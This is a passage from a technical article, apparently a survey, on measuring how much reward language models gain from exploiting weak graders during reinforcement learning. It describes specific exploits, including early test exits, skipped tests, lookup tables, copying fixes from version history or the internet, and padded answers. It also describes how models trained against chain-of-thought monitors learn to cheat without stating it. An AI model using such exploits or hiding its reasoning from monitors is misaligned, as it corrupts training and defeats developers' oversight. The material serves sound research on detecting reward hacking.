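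Rejecting honest work also affects the available gap. On 77 terminal tasks, the earlier loop reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.2% to 16.7%, but honest success also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. For a model that exploits only after failing, the extra reward per episode is (1 − p)q, where p is the honest success rate and q is the success rate of exploits on the tasks the model fails. If q equals the overall attack success rate, the extra reward falls from about 0.094 to 0.058. This 38% drop is smaller than the 57% drop in attack success because the model fails more often and so has more opportunities to exploit.

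### From hackable to profitable

Most audits don't report sincere pass rates for the tasks they examine, so they can't show how much a hackable task adds to the available gap. Zeng and colleagues do report these rates for the 102 tasks before repair. This allows a rough estimate of the gain from exploiting after a failure, again assuming that exploits work equally well on failed tasks.

| Model | Honest success | Exploit success without the grader's code | Gain after failures | Exploit success with the grader's code | Gain after failures |
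|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.5% | 43.5% | 0.04 | 82.4% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 69.9% | 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 23.2% | 0.04 | 83.3% | 0.16 |

Every task in this group is hackable, but a model that always tried to exploit them without seeing the grader's code would earn less reward than by working honestly. Claude Opus 5 would pass 23 percentage points less often. Exploiting after a failure would gain about 0.05 reward per episode. If such tasks made up 22% of the episodes in a training run, that would raise the run's average reward by only about 0.01.

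That estimate doesn't directly apply to real training, because the researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit. This excluded the tasks that were too hard for Luna to solve, where exploits add the most reward.

Rewards without an upper limit are another exception. KernelBench measures how many times faster a submitted program runs than a reference program. Zhong and colleagues describe an attacker that made the reference do useless extra work before each measurement, so the reported speedup was 93,862 times. If training used the speedup directly as the reward, one exploit could outweigh thousands of legitimate successes.

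Rajan checked the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench for signs that models had gained passes from weak tests. The submitted models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run than on other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. This difference may only show that those tasks were easier to pass, because all 28 were among the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had passed at all, correctly or not. Comparing all 32 with other tasks gave almost the same difference, 27.1 points.

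When Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets that were equally difficult and passable, the random sets did at least as well 9% of the time. For tasks exploited in at least two of the three attack runs, random sets did so only 1.4% of the time. Weak tests may therefore add something to pass rates, but most of the 28.6 points reflects which tasks can be passed. The average pass rate was 63.5% on the hackable tasks and 25.7% on the others. If most of those passes were honest, exploits were available mainly on tasks that models were more likely to pass without them.

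A more direct test is to train on weak graders. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) did this with a small 1.5-billion-parameter model and 250 short programming tasks. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and another used about a hundred stricter tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and recorded which ones passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This audit took little compute and predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

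The weak tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow over 400 training steps. On new tasks, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. About half contained real bugs, while the rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons.

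Because these were sincere attempts, the extra 8.37 points were not a realized gap, even though much of that reward was undeserved. The audit correctly found weak tests, but the model hadn't learned to exploit them. A more capable model or a longer run might have learned to. Weak graders can also do more damage than they did here. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half of the graders too permissive reduced a model's true ability by 7 points.

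## Re-scoring rewarded work against a stricter standard

Attacking an environment shows which exploits are available. To measure how much reward a model earned through exploits, a developer can re-score the work that the training grader rewarded, using a stricter measure that played no part in training. For the median task, the developer could run every rewarded program on a thousand random lists. Correct programs pass again, while the lookup table and the early exit fail. If 70 of 1,000 rewarded programs fail, 7% of the passes were undeserved.

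This percentage is a rough estimate of u, the unearned fraction of passes, which limits the realized gap. It can be larger than u because sincere attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed also fail the second scoring.

### Reward models checked by a larger reward model

The method became established in work on reward models, where the ideal second measure is human judgment. Collecting enough human judgments is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and scored the language model's answers with both the proxy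 and the gold standard.

The researchers optimized for proxy reward in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model with fixed weights writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected. The second was ordinary reinforcement learning. Under both methods, gold reward rose at first and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising.

To describe these curves, the researchers measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the starting policy. They used the KL divergence, which is larger the more the two policies differ in how likely they are to write particular answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and gold reward set to 0 at the start, the following formulas fit well:

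best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the losses that build up with distance. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Between the peak and zero, the model loses everything it had gained, but a developer who watches only the proxy reward would see steady progress.

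Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of how much the policy exploited the proxy.

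Part of the difference between proxy and gold reward would appear even without exploits. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with a high proxy reward then favors lucky errors as much as quality, so each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward. This effect alone can't make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A falling gold curve is therefore better evidence of exploitation than a widening difference between the two rewards.

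*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's choices as the gold measure.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimization brings no gain and can do harm. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Aouad and colleagues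 tested this with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting sampled answers, but did not train policies.

### Judges checked by stronger judges

Many training runs now use a language model to grade answers, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a grader's score as the sum of the gold reward, a bias and random noise. It defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training.

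The growth in the gap between the scores matters because a judge can be too generous from the start. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which grades each response with both the training judge and a stronger one every 20 steps, points out that a fixed bias shifts the whole curve by a constant, so it can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. A developer should therefore subtract any difference that existed before training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) makes a similar correction for a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. After adjusting for the early part of the run, it found that about 1.1 points of proxy reward were not matched by true reward.

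Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined individual rubric criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers counted the training judge's credit for a criterion as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

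Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With the weak judge, the share of these credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. An independent medical benchmark supports the result. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest on it at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

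Most of the wrong credits look like grading mistakes rather than cheating. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answers never made, or gave credit for mentioning the general topic. The relative shares of these mistakes stayed the same throughout training, but the weak judge made more of them as the model adapted.

The gold measure re-scores answers with the same rubric, so it can catch the judge's mistakes but not problems the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding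 material usually raised the score.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also a poor guide to how well it works as a grader in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before deciding with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies they trained reached a lower peak rating from the gold model. One policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The gold model agreed with readers' votes on only 79% of story pairs, and Raychev and colleagues did not establish that it can judge a heavily optimized policy's unusual stories.

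### A standard that cannot be wrong

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task with an exact answer. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain an access rule's decisions by naming the features responsible. Each rule is a small program that allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the request's destination. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The true reward measured how well the model's answer matched those features.

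One flawed grader checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize naming irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the model earned 0.940 from this grader, while its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A typical explanation late in training named eight features when three would have been enough. Two control runs trained on the true reward reached an average of 0.871.

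The flawed grader therefore overstated the quality of the final explanations by 0.273, and training with it instead of the true reward lowered quality by about 0.20. The realized gap is how much more the padded explanations earned from the flawed grader than sincere ones would have, and neither number measures it. A precise explanation that names the three features would also satisfy that grader. Padding earns extra reward only when a sincere explanation would have left out something necessary, so the realized gap could be much smaller than 0.273.

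The damage from an imperfect grader depended on its flaw. A model trained with a language-model judge ended at 0.865, about level with the controls. One whose grader checked only the decision and ignored the explanation ended at 0.714, and one whose grader randomly misread 30% of the features ended at 0.641. The damage from a single flaw also varied a lot. In ten runs with a second version of the training software, the grader that ignored padding lowered true reward by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.2 originally. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it. The grader's overstatement was more stable, ranging from 0.14 to 0.31. A developer who knows how much a grader overrates a model's work therefore can't infer how much harm the grader did.

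### Rewarded patches in coding data

Besides attacking environments, Rajan re-scored patches from public training data. The largest set comes from SWE-smith, whose developers released 5,016 records of an agent's work and used them to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept a record only if its patch passed the task's tests. The model learned by imitating these records rather than by reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which behavior it learned.

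Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference solution, then took one remaining patch per task from 12 software projects. Scripts ran each patch and the reference on the same inputs and gave a clear result for 873 patches. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case described in the issue.

Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 patches. It judged 60 of them, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. It considered 91 harmless, for example because they returned results in a different order, and could not decide on 18. A second model, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must call a patch wrong and 10.5% if either is enough, though no person labeled any of the cases.

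The drop from 60.7% to 6.9% shows how misleading it would be to treat every difference from the reference as unearned reward. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. The 6.9% excludes patches identical to the reference, which were about 7% of those Rajan could extract. Counting them as correct would lower the rate to roughly 6.4%. A second pass over the rest of the data brought the total to 324 wrong fixes, about 6.5% of all 5,016 records. For 290 of those fixes, Rajan has a test that the reference passes and the patch fails.

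The same procedure found 26 wrong fixes among 485 patches (5.4%) in the training data released with R2E-Gym. One set a web cookie for every subdomain of a site, although the relevant option exists to prevent that. Rajan also sampled 400 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a collection released by Nvidia. Of the 384 that gave a clear result, nine (2.3%) were wrong fixes.

Some of the difference between 6.9% and 2.3% comes from how the patches were reviewed. A patch in Open-SWE-Traces counted as wrong only if two models both called it wrong and a third, stricter review confirmed it. For another eight patches, only one of the two models objected, and counting all eight would raise the rate from 2.3% to 4.4%. A difference in data quality is still plausible, since the ranges for the two collections do not overlap, but it may be smaller than the gap between the two rates.

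These rates suggest the rough size of the realized gap. If a model passed half of its episodes and 6.9% of the passes were unearned, the bound uP would be about 0.035 reward per episode. With the highest estimate, 10.5%, it would be about 0.05. A model that adapts to one set of tests over a long reinforcement learning run may collect more unearned reward, as error rates rose with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge.

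### Why another audit found five times as many

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in work by finished models. They re-scored 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and rejected 1,545 (34.4%). This lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

The TestJack system examines each patch separately. An agent breaks the task description into requirements, looks for ones the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then decides, from the task description alone, whether the test checks something the task requires. If a requirement is only implied and most models miss it, the system attributes the failure to the description instead of the patch.

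The overall figure depends heavily on one benchmark, DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the passing attempts and 80% of the rejected ones. Its tasks are substantial additions to existing software, and a patch that must meet many requirements has more chances to miss one. Without DeepSWE, the rejection rate is 18.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are mostly bug fixes like those in SWE-smith, the rate is 7.6%, close to Rajan's 6.9%.

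The audits also use different standards for similar evidence. Rajan checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models and confirmed only 12 as wrong. The table compares this result with those of Yao and colleagues.

| Audit of passing DeepSWE patches | What counts | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | Differs from the reference on a stated requirement | 542 of 1,344 | 40.3% |
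| Rajan | Two models also call it wrong | 47 of 1,344 | 3.5% |
| Rajan | A stricter review also confirms it | 12 of 1,344 | 0.9% |
| Yao and colleagues | Fails a test written for that patch and approved by a reviewer | 1,240 of 2,848 | 43.5% |
| Yao and colleagues | Fails a test written for the task or for any patch | 1,822 of 2,848 | 64.0% |

The two audits found failures or differences at similar rates, 40.3% and 43.5%. The match may be partly a coincidence, since they covered different models and versions of the benchmark, but it suggests that the audits disagree more about which differences make a patch wrong than about how the patches behave. Rajan's final review classed 20 of the 47 remaining patches as harmless and left 15 undecided, so 0.9% is a lower bound.

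Yao and colleagues' two procedures also disagree with each other. The one that takes less work audits a few patches per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. It rejects 64% of the DeepSWE passes, but only about half of those rejections match the individual audits. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. A single audit's percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for what counts as wrong.

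### Exploits and honest errors that graders accept

A wrong patch that earns reward may be an exploit or a sincere attempt with a mistake the tests missed. Only exploits contribute to the realized gap, because a sincere policy would also make the honest mistakes.

The code in some wrong fixes leaves little doubt that they are exploits. One in the SWE-smith data skips the path that the test checks. Another recognizes the random numbers that the test generates and returns answers from a prewritten table. But the same data includes a patch that loads only 400 of 589 components, which could easily be an oversight. Rajan's reviewers sorted patches into wrong, harmless and unclear, without separating exploits from honest errors, so the 6.9% includes both. Of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces, seven were incomplete or broke something else. In the other two tasks, the tests checked only unrelated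 changes, so even a patch that ignored the issue could pass.

The 34.4% from Yao and colleagues also mixes exploits with ordinary bugs. In one DeepSWE task, a compressed file had to be smaller than an earlier version. A model exploited the test by cutting off the end of the file, which passed but made the file unreadable. In another task, a patch had an ordinary bug. It changed a list while still reading from it, which gives wrong results when a list is assigned its own elements in reverse.

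Other cases fall between the two. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may recognize an implied requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based graders don't reward behavior they don't check. The resulting patch contains no trick, and a reader can't tell whether the model overlooked the requirement or had learned to skip untested ones.

Changes over a training run provide better evidence than a single patch. When Zhang trained a small model with weak tests, rewarded answers that failed the stricter tests did not become more common. The same was true in a second model family, and in a third they became rarer. The 55 programs in the largest group of errors were all different and showed no sign of a shared trick. This pattern fits honest errors the models were already making before training.

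Padding developed differently in the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues. The average number of features the model named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another, while in the control runs it fell or stayed about the same. The model therefore learned the extra padding from training with the flawed grader. Even when a habit grows in this way, it can be hard to tell whether it is an exploit. A model that sincerely tries to satisfy a long rubric will also write longer answers, so the rising error rates that Mahmoud and colleagues found do not show how much of the behavior was an exploit.

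### What the sincere attempt would have earned

Even a perfect count of exploits in rewarded work would leave the realized gap uncertain, because re-scoring examines only what the model did. If all 60 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith sample were exploits, the model could have gained between 0 and 60 points of reward from them, depending on how many of those tasks it would have solved honestly.

The SWE-smith records can't be used to answer this question because they include only attempts that passed, so they don't show how often the agent failed or how it did on other attempts at the same task. Yao and colleagues' data includes failed attempts, so the drop from 50.6% to 33.2% puts the bound at about 0.17 per attempt if every rejected pass was an exploit. DeepSWE also has about 55 attempts per task across all the models. For each rejected pass, a researcher could check how often the same model's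 other attempts at that task survived the audit. That would roughly estimate what honest work could have earned, although the estimate could be too low if the model also took shortcuts in those attempts.

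## Counting exploits while a model trains

Re-scoring starts from work that earned reward and often happens after a run ends. A developer can also count exploits while the model is still training. Training logs hold every attempt, including the failures missing from the SWE-smith records, so the developer can see when an exploit first appears and how fast it spreads.

The developer draws a random sample of episodes from each environment and flags the suspicious ones. The simplest method is a rule that searches for a known trick, such as a command that ends the test program early. Held-out tests, like the stricter ones used for re-scoring, can catch programs that work only on the visible tests. A monitoring model can read the transcript and judge whether it shows a real attempt at the task, so it may catch tricks that nobody has listed. Some monitors see only the trained model's actions (its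 commands, code and final answer), while others also see its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they act.

People then read some of the flagged episodes to find false alarms, and ideally some unflagged ones to find missed exploits. Rajan's model judges approved many repairs that didn't work, so a monitor's verdicts also need checking.

Finally, the developer plots the rate for each environment over the course of training. If the overall rate is 1% because the model cheats every time in one environment out of a hundred, repairing that environment will fix the problem. The same 1% spread evenly over all environments would suggest a general habit, or a flaw that all the graders share.

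### Two exploits in an OpenAI run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI counted exploits while training what was then its most advanced model. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, which was much weaker at programming, checked the episodes for signs that the model had bypassed tests without writing working code.

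Two exploits spread to nearly every environment. One was the early exit from the median example, and the other raised an exception that made the test program skip a test. After noticing each exploit, the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed it, and its rate fell quickly. The monitor detected the early exits at about the same time as the researchers did, but it detected the skipped tests before they did.

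Once the researchers knew about these exploits, they could find them with a simple text search. This gave them a reference count for testing two versions of the monitor.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both exploits | Flags that matched the text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

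Reading the reasoning made a large difference because the model often stated its plan there. In one episode, it wrote that a real solution would be hard to implement and that exiting early might pass the tests.

The raw number of flags would have been an inaccurate count of the two exploits for either monitor. For every 100 uses of these exploits, the monitor without the reasoning raised about 74 flags and the monitor with it raised about 123. Some of the extra flags correctly identified other cheating, because the monitors looked for any kind and the text search covered only these two exploits. This other cheating included tricks that worked on particular tasks, such as reading the expected values out of a test file or recovering a reference solution accidentally left in the environment.

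The detection rate also depends on which exploits the model uses. The monitor given only actions detected 60% of exploits overall, but it would have detected 44% if nine in ten had been early exits. Its count could therefore fall during a run if the model shifted toward early exits, even if the number of exploits and the monitor stayed the same.

The 95% applies to two exploits that a text search can find. Baker and colleagues report finding few exploits that the monitor missed, but they call this anecdotal and acknowledge there may be many they don't know about.

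### From flags to an exploit rate

The flagged episodes include exploits that the monitor caught and sincere attempts that it flagged by mistake. Let the detection rate be the share of exploits that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate the share of sincere attempts that it flags. Then:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

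true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table shows the correction for an illustrative run in which the monitor flags 3% of episodes.

| False-positive rate | Monitor catches 95% | Monitor catches 60% | Monitor catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
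| 1% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 5.6% |

If a monitor flags 3% of episodes, the true exploit rate could be 1% or 15%, depending on the monitor's error rates. When exploits are uncommon, small changes in the false-positive rate change the estimate a lot, because most episodes contain no exploit and even a careful monitor will flag some of them. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the estimate would be zero.

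A low detection rate also magnifies sampling error. If the 3% comes from 1,000 episodes, the underlying flagged rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 4%. With a 1% false positive rate, the corresponding exploit rate is roughly 1.6–5.2% for a monitor that catches 60% of exploits, and 5–16% for one that catches 20%. Both ranges assume that the developer knows the monitor's error rates exactly.

Someone has to read unflagged episodes to learn what the monitor missed. In the example with 1% false positives, 200 random unflagged episodes would contain about 3 exploits if the monitor catches 60%, and about 17 if it catches 20%. That difference is large enough to tell the two cases apart, provided the reader recognizes the exploits. The developer could instead test the monitor on known exploits, but those are probably easier to catch than undiscovered ones.

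### Audits throughout the Avalon-M1 run

Exploits can also be found without a monitoring model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, with up to nine copies of the model working together on each task and sharing one reward. The researchers checked the environments before training, but discovered many kinds of flaw only from the model's behavior during the run.

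Every one to three days, the researchers examined the logs of 10,000 to 100,000 episodes. Automated rules searched for suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for text in the feedback that looked like a reference answer. Other checks looked for impossible results, such as an episode with two final scores, and for episodes lost to technical errors. They also rebuilt the work from the three highest-scoring episodes in each environment and checked what it actually did.

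They also looked for large groups of episodes with exactly the same score. In one environment, the model had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, because "error" was so often the right answer. Of 225 episodes, 53 ended with exactly this score.

By the end, the researchers had merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code. The table lists the researchers' categories of exploitable flaws, and one repository can appear in several rows.

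| Flaw | Example | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The environment reveals the reference answer | Feedback on failed attempts lists the hidden tests by name | 60 |
| A program passes off existing software as its own work | A server supposedly written in Rust starts one written in Python | 15 |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | The interpreter that always prints "error" | 16 |
| The model can recover the solution | The project's version history contains the later fix | 14 |
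| The reward favors the wrong behavior | Reward increases with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| A lookup table replaces the program | A compiler returns stored outputs for the known test programs | 2 |

These figures count flaws, whether or not the model exploited them. The fixes also covered problems unrelated to cheating. Tasks in 34 repositories were broken or wrongly graded, and in 23 the environment had blocked honest work or hidden its results, sometimes because of the new defenses.

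The lookup table shows how a held-out test can fail to catch an exploit. The model had to write a compiler and had access to the test programs. To detect stored answers, the grader also ran each compiler on altered copies of the programs, with different variable names and spacing. One agent built a table that ignored these differences, so it matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. When the researchers changed the programs more thoroughly, for example by writing constants in another form, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

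Repairing an environment can also make an old detection rule useless. In several software environments, agents could find the correct fix in the project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, agents began downloading it from the internet instead. A rule that searched only for commands that read the version history would have missed these downloads, and the repair would have appeared to work.

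### When training changes what a monitor catches

If the monitor affects the reward, training can favor exploits that the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues tested this with a less advanced model in similar coding environments. The model was able to edit the tests but was told not to, and they counted an episode as cheating if the code passed only because of such edits. The monitor, GPT-4o, read only the model's reasoning. When it had no effect on the reward, it caught nearly all the cheating from about halfway through training onward.

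The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. At first this clearly helped, because the model solved more tasks honestly without cheating more often. Later in training, it cheated at a significant rate, though still less than the model without the penalty. The monitor caught almost none of this cheating, and the reasoning in those episodes looked innocent.

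The correction formula then badly underestimates the cheating rate if the developer keeps using the old detection rate. Suppose the model cheats in 20% of episodes, the monitor's detection rate has fallen from 95% to 2%, and its false-positive rate is 1%. The monitor flags 1.2% of episodes. With the old detection rate, the formula gives a cheating rate of 0.2%, a hundredth of the correct value.

A monitor can influence training even if it never changes the reward directly. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor's flags to decide which bugs to repair, so exploits that the monitor missed could survive and receive more reinforcement. They saw no evidence of this effect and expected it to be much weaker than the effect of a reward penalty.

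*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also found that a monitor's overall accuracy only partly predicts the results of training with it. More accurate monitors led to less reward hacking. Among idealized monitors, they also led to better performance after training, but realistic monitors did worse than this trend predicted. Explanations that made an exploit look harmless could mislead the judging models. Systematic mistakes like this are probably more damaging than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern.

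Google has published figures from a run where this kind of pressure arose by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes three results that are easy to confuse:

- The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61% relative to its starting level.
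- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, again in relative terms.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is a change in the model's vocabulary, not in the number of exploits. The final figure is a share of the hacks, not of all episodes, so it isn't an exploit rate either. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 in its reasoning, and 80 of the 126. A monitor that caught only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10% decrease while exploits were increasing.

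In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although each condition had only one small run.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes an error that affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate mistake exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. It is unclear how much these exposures changed the models' reasoning. One contributor to the critique guesses that other parts of Anthropic's training had more effect on how much of their thinking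 the models wrote down.

Redwood Research suggests reading the exact text that the grader received in 100 random episodes. A problem affecting 8% of episodes has only about a 0.02% chance of being absent from that sample, but one affecting 0.01% has about a 99% chance of being absent. Developers can test for rare cases automatically by changing only the reasoning in a finished episode and grading it again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is influencing the reward.

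Even without such accidents, a developer needs to measure the detection rate repeatedly during a run. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose evaluations for tracking how well a monitor can understand a model from its reasoning. Developers can also look for evidence inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes how to detect it with probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Probes don't rely on the model to write down its intentions, but Redwood Research warns that training against them could make them less reliable too.

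### Exploits too rare to count

Counting also fails when exploits are very rare. If 10,000 randomly sampled episodes contain none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. A run of 10 million episodes at that rate would contain 3,000 exploits. On hard tasks, group comparison would strongly reinforce each successful exploit, so the exploit might become common later.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether importance sampling could measure how often a model uses a rare exploit. The method makes the rare event common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the model begins its reasoning in a certain way once in 100,000 attempts, and then uses an exploit 10% of the time. Ordinary sampling would need about a million episodes to find one exploit that starts this way. If the researchers supply the opening, 1,000 attempts give about 100 exploits. Multiplying the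 10% by the chance of the opening gives the original rate of one in a million.

In practice there are many possible openings, so the researchers draw them from another source. They weight each resulting exploit by p/q, where p is the probability that the model would write that opening and q is the probability that the source would. Attempts without an exploit count as zero, and the average over all attempts estimates the exploit rate.

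To find suitable openings, EleutherAI trained a copy of the model to produce exploits without reasoning, then let it reason before answering. Its reasoning often led to exploits but resembled the original model's. The researchers used the first few words of this reasoning as openings for the model under study, which had 20 billion parameters and was learning to exploit graders in coding tasks. They compared the estimates with direct counts at several points in its training.

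| Checkpoint | Exploit rate from direct counting | Estimate from importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |

Early estimates were too low by a factor of hundreds to about 100,000. Even when exploits were common, the method was noisy enough to produce the estimate of 110%, which is impossible for a rate. The early estimates failed partly because the openings all pointed toward deliberate cheating, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. The reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of exploits at checkpoint 15 and 16.7% at checkpoint 44. A monitor that looks for stated intentions would probably miss many of the same early exploits.

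The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first two checkpoints perfectly separated the cases in which the exploit rate later exceeded 10% from those in which it did not. There were only 16 cases, though, and most of the negative ones came from models that EleutherAI had trained on unrelated data. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, instead of reinforcement learning. Predicting which exploits will emerge in a real run would be much harder, especially for kinds of exploit that nobody thought to include.

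### What the flagged episodes earned

To get from an exploit rate to the realized gap, a developer has to compare the rewards of flagged and unflagged episodes on the same tasks. Most counts omit this step, although the necessary rewards are already in the log when the model attempts each task several times. For each task with both kinds of attempt, the developer can calculate:

contribution to the gap = share of all episodes that are flagged attempts at this task × (average flagged reward − average unflagged reward)

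Adding up the contributions gives an estimate for the run.

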